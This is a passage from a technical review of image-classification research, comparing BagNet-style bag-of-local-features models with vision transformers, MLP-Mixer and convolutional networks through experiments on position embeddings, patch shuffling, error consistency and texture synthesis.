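Setting the position embeddings to zero after training lowered accuracy by between 41 and 61 points. Nguyen and colleagues' network without embeddings has the same restriction but scored 81.2%, because it was trained that way. The drop therefore measures how much a particular network relies on position. Nguyen and colleagues' result shows how well a network can do when it learns without that information.

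Some of the loss could be general damage, because the later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Mannes and colleagues therefore tried a narrower intervention. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that enter the third of the twelve layers. This network rewrites each token's vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 3,840. Between 18 and 24 features per model responded to location, and most of these were active in a narrow band of rows or columns, whatever the photograph showed.

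They then exchanged the values of these features between tokens in the three models other than DeiT-III. Taking the values from the same location in another photograph lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Taking them from a different location in the same photograph lowered it by 24 to 31 points more, even though the pixels and all the other features stayed the same. In one example, the network's prediction changed from a coffee pot to a water jug. Both exchanges replace the same features with naturally occurring values, so general damage is unlikely to explain the larger drop.

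Newer transformers often use rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors q(xᵢ) and k(xⱼ) in every layer by angles that depend on each token's row and column. Switching off all the rotations lowered the accuracy of one ViT-B from 84.6% to 38.8%, and that of two other models from 83.9% to 29.5% and from 81.3% to 24.0%. When the rotations were off only in the first six layers, the same ViT-B still scored 70.5%, because the later layers still encoded position.

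These networks clearly use the location of tokens, but the accuracy losses do not show what they use it for. Joining a contour across the border between two neighbouring tokens requires location information, but the joined contour is at most 32 pixels wide, so it would fit inside a BagNet-33 patch. A network that used location only to join such contours could lose a lot of accuracy without it, even if it never used the overall shape of objects.

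### One permutation shared by all images

A network can also be unaffected by a rearrangement while still being sensitive to order. MLP-Mixer (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) is an example. Like a vision transformer, it turns a photograph into a table with one row per token and one column per feature, but it has no attention. In each layer, one small network combines the values in each column, which mixes information between locations, and another combines the values in each row, which mixes the features of one token. The column network has a separate weight for each location, so Mixer is sensitive to token order and needs no position embeddings.

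Tolstikhin and colleagues chose one random rearrangement of the tokens and one random rearrangement of the 256 pixels within each token, and applied both to every image in training and testing. They trained Mixer and a ResNet-50 on JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million images, and measured accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier fitted to five images per class. The rearrangements made no difference to Mixer, but the ResNet-50's accuracy dropped significantly.

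A short calculation explains Mixer's result. Let X be the table of tokens, W the first weights of the network that works on columns, and P the matrix that rearranges the tokens. Then

W X = (W Pᵀ)(P X)

because Pᵀ undoes P. For every Mixer that works on ordinary photographs there is thus another, with its weights in a different order, that gives the same answers on the rearranged ones. Training starts from random weights and favours neither. The same reasoning applies to the pixels within a token, whose weights can also change places. ResNet has no such freedom, since its small windows always combine neighbouring pixels.

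Mixer can therefore still learn the arrangement of a photograph when the patches of every image are rearranged in the same way. The third token always comes from the same place in the image, so a wheel's position relative to the handlebar can still be worked out from the new token numbers. A different rearrangement for each image would destroy this information, but it would not change an order-blind network's output.

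Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, found direct signs that a transformer learns spatial structure. They cut the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset, into tiles and rearranged the tiles of every image in the same way. A transformer with 2 by 2 pixel tokens was equally accurate for every tile size they tried, while the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and VGG-19 lost accuracy when the tiles were small. The transformer's learned position embeddings looked disorganised until Jelassi and colleagues reversed the rearrangement. Tokens that had been neighbours in the original images then had similar embeddings, which showed that the network had recovered the neighbourhoods from the data.

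### Mixing pixels from different tokens

A shared rearrangement does more harm when it moves pixels from one token to another. Nguyen and colleagues exchanged random pairs of pixels, the same pairs in every image, before they divided the images into tokens. They then trained ViT-B with learned position embeddings:

| Pairs exchanged | Share of all pairs | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82.8% |
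| 1,000 | 4.0% | 81.9% |
| 10,000 | 39.9% | 80.5% |
| 20,000 | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 57.6% |

The full exchange lowered accuracy by 25.2 points. Most of the loss came in the last step, probably because about a fifth of the pixels are still in place after 20,000 exchanges. Each token then has roughly 50 pixels in their original positions, enough for a coarse version of its contents.

The 25.2 points and the 1.5 points for position embeddings come from different kinds of test, so comparing them doesn't show that order within tokens matters far more than order between them. Leaving out the position embeddings withholds information from the network. The shared exchange of pixels only makes the arrangement harder to learn, since a suitable network could undo it. It also makes every token a mixture of pixels from all over the photograph. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this mixing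 is what hurts accuracy, because the transformer applies the same weights to every token, which works best when all tokens contain the same kind of thing.

Their main experiment supports this explanation. They made every pixel its own token, so that nothing in the architecture linked neighbouring pixels, and let the network learn the position embeddings. On ImageNet photographs at reduced resolution, this version was more accurate than one with 2 by 2 pixel tokens at all three model sizes they tried, scoring 76.9% against 75.6% at the largest. They conclude that vision models do not need locality, meaning a built-in preference for relating nearby pixels. BagNet is local in a different sense, because it cannot relate distant pixels. A network can do well without the built-in preference and still rely mostly on local evidence.

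### Larger patches with order-blindness and additivity intact

The opposite experiment keeps BagNet's order-blindness and additivity and relaxes only the patch size. Chen, Bardes and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning*, did this with networks that learn their features without labels:

1. Cut two image patches of a fixed size from random places in each photograph and alter their colours.
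2. Turn each patch into a vector, its embedding, with a ResNet.
3. Pass the embedding through a small additional network, and train both networks so that patches from the same photograph get similar outputs, with a further term that stops all outputs from becoming identical.
4. After training, average the embeddings of many patches from one photograph and fit a linear classifier to the averages.

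Chen and colleagues explain why this procedure can produce useful features without labels. For one common training objective, they prove that the network learns to make the product of two patches' outputs, z₁ · z₂, proportional to the ratio

p(x₁, x₂) / (p(x₁) p(x₂))

The numerator is the probability that patches x₁ and x₂ occur in the same photograph, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. Patches that appear together more often than chance get similar outputs. For example, the outputs for a beak and a feathered wing become similar because the two often appear in the same photographs, even though they do not look alike. The features contain information about which things occur together, but not how they are arranged.

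On full ImageNet, embeddings of 32 by 32 pixel patches gave a top-1 accuracy of 62%. BagNet-33, with patches of nearly the same size, reaches about 65.5%. The two methods share little besides the three restrictions and a ResNet-50 starting point, so the 62% result is fairly independent confirmation that patches of this size can support an accuracy over 60%.

They tested much larger patches on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels covers a fifth of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. For comparison, they trained the same networks on crops of varying size, from 64 by 64 pixels up to the entire 224 by 224 input. The rows are four standard methods of learning without labels:

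| Method | One 100-pixel patch | Average of 16 patches | Trained on varied crops, whole image | Trained on varied crops, average of 16 crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 45.7% | 76.1% | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| TCR | 45.6% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| VICReg | 46.1% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 79.1% |
| BYOL | 47.3% | 77.9% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

Averaging 16 patches raises accuracy by about 30 points over a single patch and brings it within 1.4 points of the whole-image result. Chen and colleagues describe patch-based training as similar to or even better than standard training. This is a little generous, because averaging over several views also improves the standard networks. When both kinds of network average 16 views, the patch-trained ones trail by 1.5 to 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the patch-trained networks beat the whole-image result by a fraction of a point,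 but they also trail, by about a point, when both kinds average 256 views.

The gap is wider on full ImageNet. A patch-trained network reached 67.9% with 16 patches, while standard VICReg reached 73.2% on whole images and 74.2% with 16 crops. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to untuned training settings. They may be right, but telling apart 1,000 classes may also require more of the image than telling apart 100.

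They also examined a standard VICReg network trained on crops of all sizes. For 512 photographs, they compared the embedding of the whole image with the average embedding of 100 by 100 pixel patches. The two became more alike as the number of patches grew from one to about 1,000, so the whole-image embedding was roughly an average of patch embeddings. This is limited evidence that ordinary networks work as bags of features, because VICReg's training objective rewards the network for giving different crops of a photograph similar outputs. Training with class labels does not include that reward. Each patch also covers a fifth of the image, so it can contain a good deal of global structure.

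A global average discards spatial information, so Chen and colleagues averaged within regions of the image and joined the results into one long vector, much as a spatial pyramid does for visual words. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 90.2% to 93.1% for SimCLR and from 91.5% to 93.5% for BYOL. The lower figures come from whole-image features, so the gains do not measure the value of coarse position alone.

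### Local features that interact

A model can also keep locality but give up additivity, as the scattering network by Oyallon and colleagues (2017) does by using a nonlinear classifier. Its 14 by 14 pixel features come from fixed wave-like filters at several scales and orientations, so only the later stages learn from data.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry and colleagues (2021) also build features from small patches, by comparing them with a stored dictionary. Chen and colleagues group this work with BagNet as a demonstration that pooled patch features achieve most of the performance of supervised learning.

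A nonlinear classifier applied after pooling can respond to combinations of averaged features, such as rims and handlebars, but it has no access to the individual patches. Attention acts before pooling, so it can compare individual patch tokens, for instance to check whether two wheels have the same colour.

Jelassi and colleagues instead made the attention weights aᵢⱼ depend only on the positions of the two tokens, not on their contents, so each location combines information from the same other locations in every photograph. On ImageNet, a very small transformer of this kind reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the normal version. Transformers can thus do without either position or content matching and lose a few points of accuracy, provided that they are trained under the restriction. The two losses come from networks of different sizes, so comparing them does not show whether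 position or content matters more.

### Comparing the restrictions

The table below gives top-1 accuracy on the full 1,000 classes. All the models that score above 70% combine information from distant parts of the photograph before the final average. The order-blind transformer is among them, so a model can ignore order and still be accurate. The effects of locality and additivity are harder to separate, because attention removes both restrictions at once. The additive models were also trained with older or less carefully tuned methods, and nobody in these studies trained a strictly local model with modern ones.

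| Model | Local | Order-blind | Additive | Top-1 accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17, retrained | yes | yes | yes | 58.3% | berenslab |
| BagNet-33, retrained | yes | yes | yes | 65.5% | berenslab |
| Average of 32-pixel patch embeddings | yes | yes | yes | 62% | Chen and colleagues |
| VICReg on whole images | no | no | no | 73.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| ViT-B trained without position embeddings | no | yes | no | 81.2% | Nguyen and colleagues |
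| ViT-B trained with learned position embeddings | no | no | no | 82.8% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DeiT-III ViT-B, embeddings set to zero after training | no | yes | no | 23.5% | Mannes and colleagues |
| Very small ViT, attention by position only | no | no | no | 68.9% | Jelassi and colleagues |
| MLP-Mixer, Base size, trained on ImageNet | no | no | no | 76.4% | Tolstikhin and colleagues |

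## Do ordinary networks behave like BagNets?

Brendel and Bethge made four comparisons on unscrambled photographs to find out whether ordinary networks classify images similarly to BagNet. They correlated the networks' logits, tested whether distant parts of an image interact, compared errors class by class, and covered the regions that BagNet uses as evidence. They warn that no single number can answer the question, partly because researchers lack a sensible measure of the distance between two networks. Later studies compared errors on individual images, and two of them included a BagNet.

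### Correlation between logits

The simplest comparison is the Pearson correlation between the logits of BagNet and VGG-16 for the same photographs. It is 1 if plotting one set of logits against the other gives a rising straight line, and about 0 if the two sets are unrelated. The correlation was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. A linear function of BagNet-9's logits therefore accounts for 49% (0.70²) of the variance in VGG-16's logits, and a linear function of BagNet-33's accounts for 77% (0.88²).

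The values are hard to interpret without a baseline. Brendel and Bethge did not report the correlation between VGG-16 and another ordinary network, or between VGG-16 and a model known to rely on global shape. Any two accurate classifiers will correlate to some extent, because both respond to what the photograph shows. If each model's logits consist of a part that both models share and a part of its own, and the separate parts are independent and equally variable, the correlation is

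r = V(shared) / (V(shared) + V(own))

where V is the variance. Suppose that two classifiers look at a photograph of a dog, and that each raises the logits of all 120 dog breeds by 3. Apart from that, their logits vary independently with a variance of 1. The shared variance is 3² × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.95, since 12% of the classes are dogs, and the correlation is 0.95 / 1.95, or about 0.49. The two models agree only that the picture shows some kind of dog, and one may have recognised it by its fur and the other by its outline.

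The correlation should also rise with accuracy, because more accurate models share more correct information. BagNet becomes more accurate as its patches grow, so the increase from 0.70 to 0.88 does not show that BagNet-33 works more like VGG-16 than BagNet-9 does. Brendel and Bethge call the correlation only a first hint, because it does not show how a network reached its decision.

There is a baseline for right and wrong answers, though not for logits. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models, including AlexNet and various VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and Inception networks. For each pair of models, they computed the share of images that both got right or both got wrong. The average was 0.85, whereas models with the same accuracies and independent errors would have averaged 0.62. Strong agreement is therefore normal among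 ImageNet classifiers. The models all learned the same task and many have similar designs, but the result suggests that BagNet would agree with VGG-16 considerably, whatever method it used.

### Interactions between distant parts

Additivity makes a more specific prediction. Let x be a photograph, ℓ(x) the logit of one class and δᵢ the change to the pixels that covers region i. If the regions are far enough apart, an additive model with local features satisfies

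ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

The left side is how much the logit falls when all regions are covered at once, and the right side is the sum of the falls when each region is covered alone. For BagNet-q, the two sides are equal whenever more than q pixels separate the regions.

An invented example shows how interactions break the equation. Three models each give a photograph of a bicycle a logit of 10 for "bicycle", and an experimenter covers the front wheel, the rear wheel or both:

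| Model | Logit, front wheel covered | Logit, rear wheel covered | Logit, both covered | Sum of separate falls | Joint fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up evidence | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Needs only one wheel | 9 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Needs a pair of wheels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |

Covering one wheel barely changes the second model's output, because the other wheel still supports the answer. The third model loses most of its evidence when either wheel is covered. In both models, the effect of covering one wheel depends on whether the other is visible.

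Brendel and Bethge divided each photograph into a grid of squares and filled every second square in every second row with that square's average colour. This covered about a quarter of the image and left gaps as wide as the squares between them. With squares of 28 pixels, a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 64 squares, of which 16 are covered. The network then classifies the intact photograph, 16 versions with a different one of these squares covered in each, and one version with all 16 covered. Most objects fill much of the image, so the covered squares should include many features that matter for the class. Brendel and Bethge computed the Pearson correlation between the two sides of the equation and repeated the test with squares of different sizes.

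VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts of an image more than about 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. On this measure, VGG-16 resembles BagNet-33, although VGG-16's receptive fields are far larger.

However, Pearson correlation ignores scale, so a high value does not prove additivity. Suppose that in four photographs the logit falls by a total of 2, 4, 6 and 8 when parts of the image are covered separately, but by only 1, 2, 3 and 4 when they are covered together. The correlation is exactly 1, yet each joint fall is half what an additive model would give. A network could behave like this if its logit cannot fall much further once the object is unrecognisable. The slope of the best-fitting line would have shown the difference, since it is 1 for an additive model and 0.5 in this example. A correlation below 1 does rule out exact additivity,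 so the test gives stronger evidence that deeper networks combine parts of the image non-additively than that VGG-16 adds them up.

The test also doesn't show whether a network ignores the positions of features. A spatial pyramid with a linear classifier would pass it perfectly, even though its output depends on where features occur. VGG-16 has separate weights for each location in its first fully connected layer, so it could be nearly additive and still sensitive to position.

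The covered squares themselves may cause part of the difference between the joint fall and the separate falls. A regular grid of flat squares is unlike the photographs the network was trained on, and 16 squares are more unusual than one. Blurring the regions, or filling them with plausible background, would show how much the result depends on the kind of cover.

### Errors by class

If two networks use the same cues, they should do poorly on the same classes. Brendel and Bethge plotted the top-5 error of BagNet-33 in each of the 1,000 classes against that of ordinary networks. For comparison, they also plotted VGG-11 against VGG-16, which share a design but have 11 and 16 layers. They judged the distribution of errors to be fairly consistent between models.

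Some ImageNet classes are hard for any classifier, either because they closely resemble another class, as many dog breeds do, or because many of their photographs show several objects. Two models with different methods can therefore have similar patterns of errors across classes.

Averaging over a class also hides which photographs a model gets wrong. The validation set has 50 photographs per class. If two networks each misclassify 10 of the teapot photographs, the class-wise comparison shows perfect agreement for that class, whether they fail on the same 10 or on two sets with no overlap.

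Comparing the errors of VGG-11 and VGG-16 gives a useful upper reference point, since these networks very probably work alike. The comparison lacks a lower one, such as a classifier that sees only outlines, trained to about the same accuracy. If that classifier's errors had matched VGG-16's as well as BagNet-33's did, the match between BagNet-33 and VGG-16 would not have been evidence that they use a similar strategy.

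### Covering the regions that BagNet uses

Brendel and Bethge used BagNet's heatmaps to find out whether ordinary networks depend on the same parts of a photograph:

1. Rank the 8 by 8 pixel squares of a photograph by their importance in a BagNet heatmap.
2. Cover the highest-ranked squares, a few more at each step.
3. Record how far the probability of the leading class falls in an ordinary network.

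Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet's heatmaps with randomly chosen squares and with four attribution methods, which estimate from a network's internal calculations how much each pixel contributed to its output. The attribution methods had an advantage because they had full access to the network under test, whereas BagNet's heatmaps came from a different network.

DeepLIFT was the most effective of the four attribution methods for every network, judged by the average probability of the leading class after 100 squares, or about 13% of the photograph, were masked. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the photograph with its activity on a reference image.

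| Network under test | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 heatmap | BagNet-17 heatmap | BagNet-33 heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

A lower value means the heatmap was better at finding squares the network needed. BagNet-17's heatmaps were the best for all four networks, but they beat DeepLIFT's by only 0.011 for VGG-16, compared with about 0.1 for the other three. BagNet-33's heatmaps were worse than DeepLIFT's for VGG-16. The regions that matter to BagNets therefore also matter to ordinary networks.

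This test shows where the networks find their evidence but not how they combine it. Covering the wheels of a bicycle removes both two pieces of local evidence and the arrangement of two wheels and a frame. A network that recognised bicycles only by this arrangement would be affected as much as BagNet. Any heatmap that reliably highlights the object, or its most distinctive parts, should do well on this test.

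The attribution methods may also be weak competitors. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) points out that some visualisation methods later turned out to be misleading. If DeepLIFT gives a poor account of what ResNet-152 uses, BagNet could score better without giving a good one. A stronger competitor would be a search that covers squares one at a time and keeps those that lower the probability most.

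VGG-16 lost the most confidence. Brendel and Bethge take the smaller losses of the deeper networks as a sign that those networks rely on relationships over larger distances. That fits the interaction test, but the deeper networks could also have kept more confidence because they have more backup cues, even if all the cues are local. For example, a network might still recognise a dog from its paws after losing the eyes and nose.

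### Errors on the same images

Comparing answers image by image avoids the averaging in the class-wise test. Two accurate networks will give the same verdict on many images by chance, so a fair comparison has to subtract this agreement. Error consistency does so with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure how well two raters agree:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, the share of images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. The agreement expected by chance is c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. κ is about 0 if the classifiers' errors are independent, 1 if they err on exactly the same images, and negative if they agree less often than expected by chance.

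Suppose two networks classify 1,000 photographs, and the first gets 800 right and the second 700. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 560 and both wrong on 60, so c_exp is 0.62. If both are in fact right on 675 and both wrong on 175, c_obs is 0.85 and κ is (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.61. These values of c_exp and c_obs match the averages that Mania and colleagues found for their 66 models, so a typical pair of ImageNet networks has a κ of roughly 0.6.

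In this example, the weaker network is right on only 25 photographs that the stronger one gets wrong. Real networks show the same pattern. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that, in pairs drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of the images, and on fewer than 5% for 76% of the pairs. A weaker model mostly repeats the stronger one's errors and adds others.

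Geirhos and colleagues regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They compare this to two sorting algorithms, which always produce the same list but by different steps. Among the 16 convolutional networks they tested, the average κ between two networks was 0.45 for ordinary photographs, 0.48 for line drawings, 0.62 for images with conflicting shape and texture, and 0.67 for silhouettes. The highest value for line drawings, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect.

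BagNet was not among these networks. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, give a few values for BagNet-9. They suspected that networks make similar errors because they learn from similar data and pick up the same shortcuts, cues that predict the label without defining the object. A network too restricted to use those shortcuts should then make different errors. They compared ResNet-50 with several other networks on sketches, photographs in the style of paintings, line drawings, silhouettes and images with conflicting cues. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, and the network in the third row learned from ImageNet photographs redrawn in the style of paintings:

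| κ with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painting style | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Conflicting cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, trained on painting styles | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

BagNet-9 agreed with ResNet-50 less than ViT-S did on every kind of image. The difference was largest for silhouettes, where most 9-pixel patches contain only black, only white or a short piece of border. It was smallest for the images with conflicting cues, where small patches still contain surface texture. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that BagNet-9 may be flexible enough to learn nearly the same rule as ResNet-50 for such images, but they acknowledge that this hypothesis may be wrong.

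On three of the five kinds of image, ResNet-50 agreed more with BagNet-9, which was trained on the same photographs, than with another ResNet-50 trained on redrawn ones. Similar errors can therefore come from similar training data as well as from similar architecture.

A difference in accuracy between two networks limits how high κ can be. The supplement to *Beyond accuracy* shows that observed agreement cannot exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. If ResNet-50 classified 60% of the silhouettes correctly and BagNet-9 only 20%, agreement by chance would be 0.44. Observed agreement would be at most 0.60, when ResNet-50 was right on every image that BagNet-9 got right, and κ would then be only 0.29. These accuracies are invented, but BagNet-9 is much less accurate than ResNet-50 even on ordinary photographs. Its low κ scores may therefore come partly from the accuracy gap, and they do not carry over to BagNet-33,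 which is more accurate and has logits closer to those of VGG-16.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) raises a further doubt about high κ values between ordinary networks. Using decoders fitted to the networks and to recordings from monkeys' brains, it found an average κ of 0.23 between networks, about the same as the 0.22 between two monkeys. It attributes much higher values, like those in *Beyond accuracy*, to biases in the decisions. For example, if two networks answer "bird" whenever they can't classify a line drawing, both will be right on birds and wrong on most other drawings, so their κ will be high even if they recognise nothing else in the same way.

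### Easy and hard images

Networks find the same individual images difficult, as much as the same classes. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2022), in *Trivial or Impossible*, measured this on the ImageNet validation set with 11 very different models, including BagNet-33, ResNet-152, a vision transformer, a recurrent network and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. They called an image trivial if at most one model misclassified it, and impossible if at most one classified it correctly. Of the images, 46.0% were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. Apart from single exceptions, the models could differ only on the remaining 42.5%.

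A separate experiment varied a small ResNet's architecture, the order of its training images, and its random starting weights. Each change had about the same effect, with κ staying near 0.7. Even networks that differ only by chance are far from perfect agreement, so 0.7 is a more realistic ceiling for κ than 1.

People with no experience of machine learning could tell which of two images was easier for a neural network in 81% of cases. Much of the difficulty must therefore be visible in the image, for instance when the object is tiny or half hidden. This supports the suspicion that agreement between BagNet-33 and VGG-16, by class or by image, comes partly from the photographs.

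When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, agreement between models fell sharply, to near zero for many pairs. They conclude that these images had hidden real differences between the models. But the selection must explain some of the fall, because it discards images on which the models agree. With only two models and no exceptions allowed, it would discard every case of agreement. With 11 models the effect is weaker, and a pair can still agree on the remaining images, as Meding and colleagues point out. A cleaner test would choose the images with one set of models and measure agreement in another.

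### From similar behaviour to a shared strategy

Brendel and Bethge infer from these comparisons, and from VGG-16's high accuracy on texturised images, that many networks partly follow a bag-of-features strategy. They call VGG-16 particularly close to a bag of features, but acknowledge that deeper networks show stronger interactions between image parts and are less sensitive to having small regions covered. In their abstract, they make the bolder claim that progress over the older methods was achieved mostly by "better fine-tuning rather than by qualitatively different decision strategies".

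The results are better evidence that VGG-16 behaves like a BagNet than that deep networks in general do. A network that relied on global shape could also produce logits that correlate with BagNet's, do poorly on the same classes and depend on the same regions of the photograph. Of the four comparisons, only the interaction test clearly distinguishes adding up local evidence from relating distant parts, and the deeper networks behaved less like BagNet in that test, so the paper doesn't show that all deep networks work like BagNets.

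A network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, without integrating information globally. Sometimes changing a single pixel is enough, and even an additive model like BagNet can fail this way. If the changed pixel makes the patches around it give extreme evidence for the wrong class, the average over all patches can shift enough to alter the answer.

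The stronger interactions in ResNet and DenseNet have two possible explanations. These networks may apply a more nonlinear classifier to small local features, so that a wheel counts for more when there is a saddle elsewhere in the picture. Or they may still add up evidence, but from features much larger than 33 pixels, so two covered squares 30 pixels apart often fall within the same feature. Covering squares farther apart could help distinguish these explanations. If the features are merely larger, the interactions should vanish once the gap exceeds their width, but if the networks combine distant features nonlinearly, some interaction should remain at any distance. This test is hard to run on a 224-pixel photograph, because features 100 pixels wide would require gaps of nearly half the image. Features that wide would also be large enough to contain the global shape of many objects.

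## Ordinary networks on images with scrambled parts

BagNet's output stays the same when the features it detects change places. The interaction test could not show whether ordinary networks share this property, because a network can add up evidence and still be sensitive to position. Scrambling an image tests this more directly, since a network that only collects local features should recognise an object even when its parts are in the wrong places. It is difficult to move the parts without changing them, because receptive fields overlap and cutting up a photograph therefore alters many of the features that a network detects in it.

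### Texturised images

Brendel and Bethge avoided cutting by using a texture synthesis algorithm that Gatys and colleagues published in 2015. It builds a new image that contains much the same features as a photograph, in other places:

1. Run the photograph through a trained VGG network and record the features at several layers. Let Fᵢ(p) be the strength of feature i at position p in one layer.
2. For each layer, compute the Gram matrix, which has one entry for every pair of features: Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p).
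3. Start from an image of random noise and compute its Gram matrices in the same way.
4. Adjust the pixels of the noise image in small steps that bring its Gram matrices closer to those of the photograph, and stop when they nearly match.

Summing over positions removes information about location. Suppose a layer has a rim feature and a handlebar feature, and their strengths at three positions are (4, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 6). The matrix entry for rim with rim is 4² + 4² = 32, the entry for handlebar with handlebar is 6² = 36, and the entry for rim with handlebar is 0. Reordering the positions gives the same matrix. The rim-handlebar entry would be above zero if both features occurred at the same position, so the matrix also records which features coincide.

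VGG-16's accuracy was 90.1% on the original photographs and 79.4% on the texturised versions. Brendel and Bethge do not name the measure here, but 90.1% is VGG-16's top-5 accuracy. They write that people find the task much harder without global shape, but they give no human scores. Since VGG-16's design does not force it to tolerate rearrangement, the small loss suggests that it learned to treat features much the same wherever they occur.

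There are two reasons not to extend this result to other networks. First, the algorithm matched the features of a VGG network, so it preserved what such a network responds to and let everything else change. This gives VGG-16 an advantage over people and other networks. Second, the matched features may contain more spatial arrangement than the word "texture" suggests. By the receptive field formula, VGG-16's features are 40 pixels wide at the end of the third of its five convolutional stages, 92 at the end of the fourth and 196 at the end of the fifth. Brendel and Bethge don't specify which hidden layers they used, but if these included the fourth stage, the texturised images could preserve arrangements nearly three times as wide as a BagNet-33 patch.

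The other reason is that the method does not work for ResNet and DenseNet. Brendel and Bethge say nobody fully understands why, but suggest the stronger interactions between image parts in these networks may be responsible. The failure could also come from the fourth step, the search over pixels. If that search does not find a good match, the resulting image cannot show how ResNet classifies photographs. Testing ResNet on the images synthesised from VGG's features would have given a usable figure.

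### Patch shuffle with networks and people

Patch shuffle cuts a photograph into a grid of equal tiles and rearranges them at random. It needs no image synthesis, so it works with any network. In *RANDOM MASK* (2020), an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 99.58%, 82.66% and 17.56% on progressively finer grids, the finest being 8 by 8. *RANDOM MASK* assumes that people would find such images difficult.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested people and networks on the same shuffled images. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories such as dog, airplane and knife. Each photograph had five versions: intact, shuffled on a 3 by 3 grid, shuffled on a 6 by 6 grid, smoothed to reduce texture, and grey. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then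 chose a category from an alphabetical list or clicked "not clear". For the networks, they added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes within each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 50%.

The table below gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the intact ones. ConvNeXtV2, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50. DeiT, ViT and CLIP ViT are vision transformers.

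| | 3 by 3 grid | 6 by 6 grid | Smoothed | Accuracy on intact images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.969 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| DeiT | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 | 0.932 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.940 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.929 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.954 |
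| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.761 | 0.881 |

On the 3 by 3 grid, where tiles are about 75 pixels wide, every network kept at least 79% of its accuracy. On the 6 by 6 grid, where tiles are about 37 pixels wide, they kept between 22% and 76%. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the difference between 0.276 and 0.618 must come from training. The standard version trained for 100 passes through the data with random crops and mirror images. The modern recipe used 600 passes and altered the images much more heavily.

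Even on the finer grid, people kept 76% of their accuracy after a very short look. This contradicts the usual assumption that shuffling makes pictures unrecognisable to people, at least for 37-pixel tiles and 16 broad categories.

The 50% rule for networks affects the comparison with people. When Burgert and colleagues instead accepted each network's most probable category, relative accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid rose from 0.276 to 0.361 for the standard ResNet-50, from 0.618 to 0.665 for the modern one, and from 0.647 to 0.748 for ConvNeXtV2. ConvNeXtV2's 0.748 is almost the same as the human figure. Neither rule matches the human task exactly, because people could decline to answer but did not have to be more than 50% sure.

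The choice of photographs probably helped as well. Burgert and colleagues mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and added some by hand where there were too few. These photographs may be unusually rich in the local cues that a ResNet-50 can use.

### Texture or local shape

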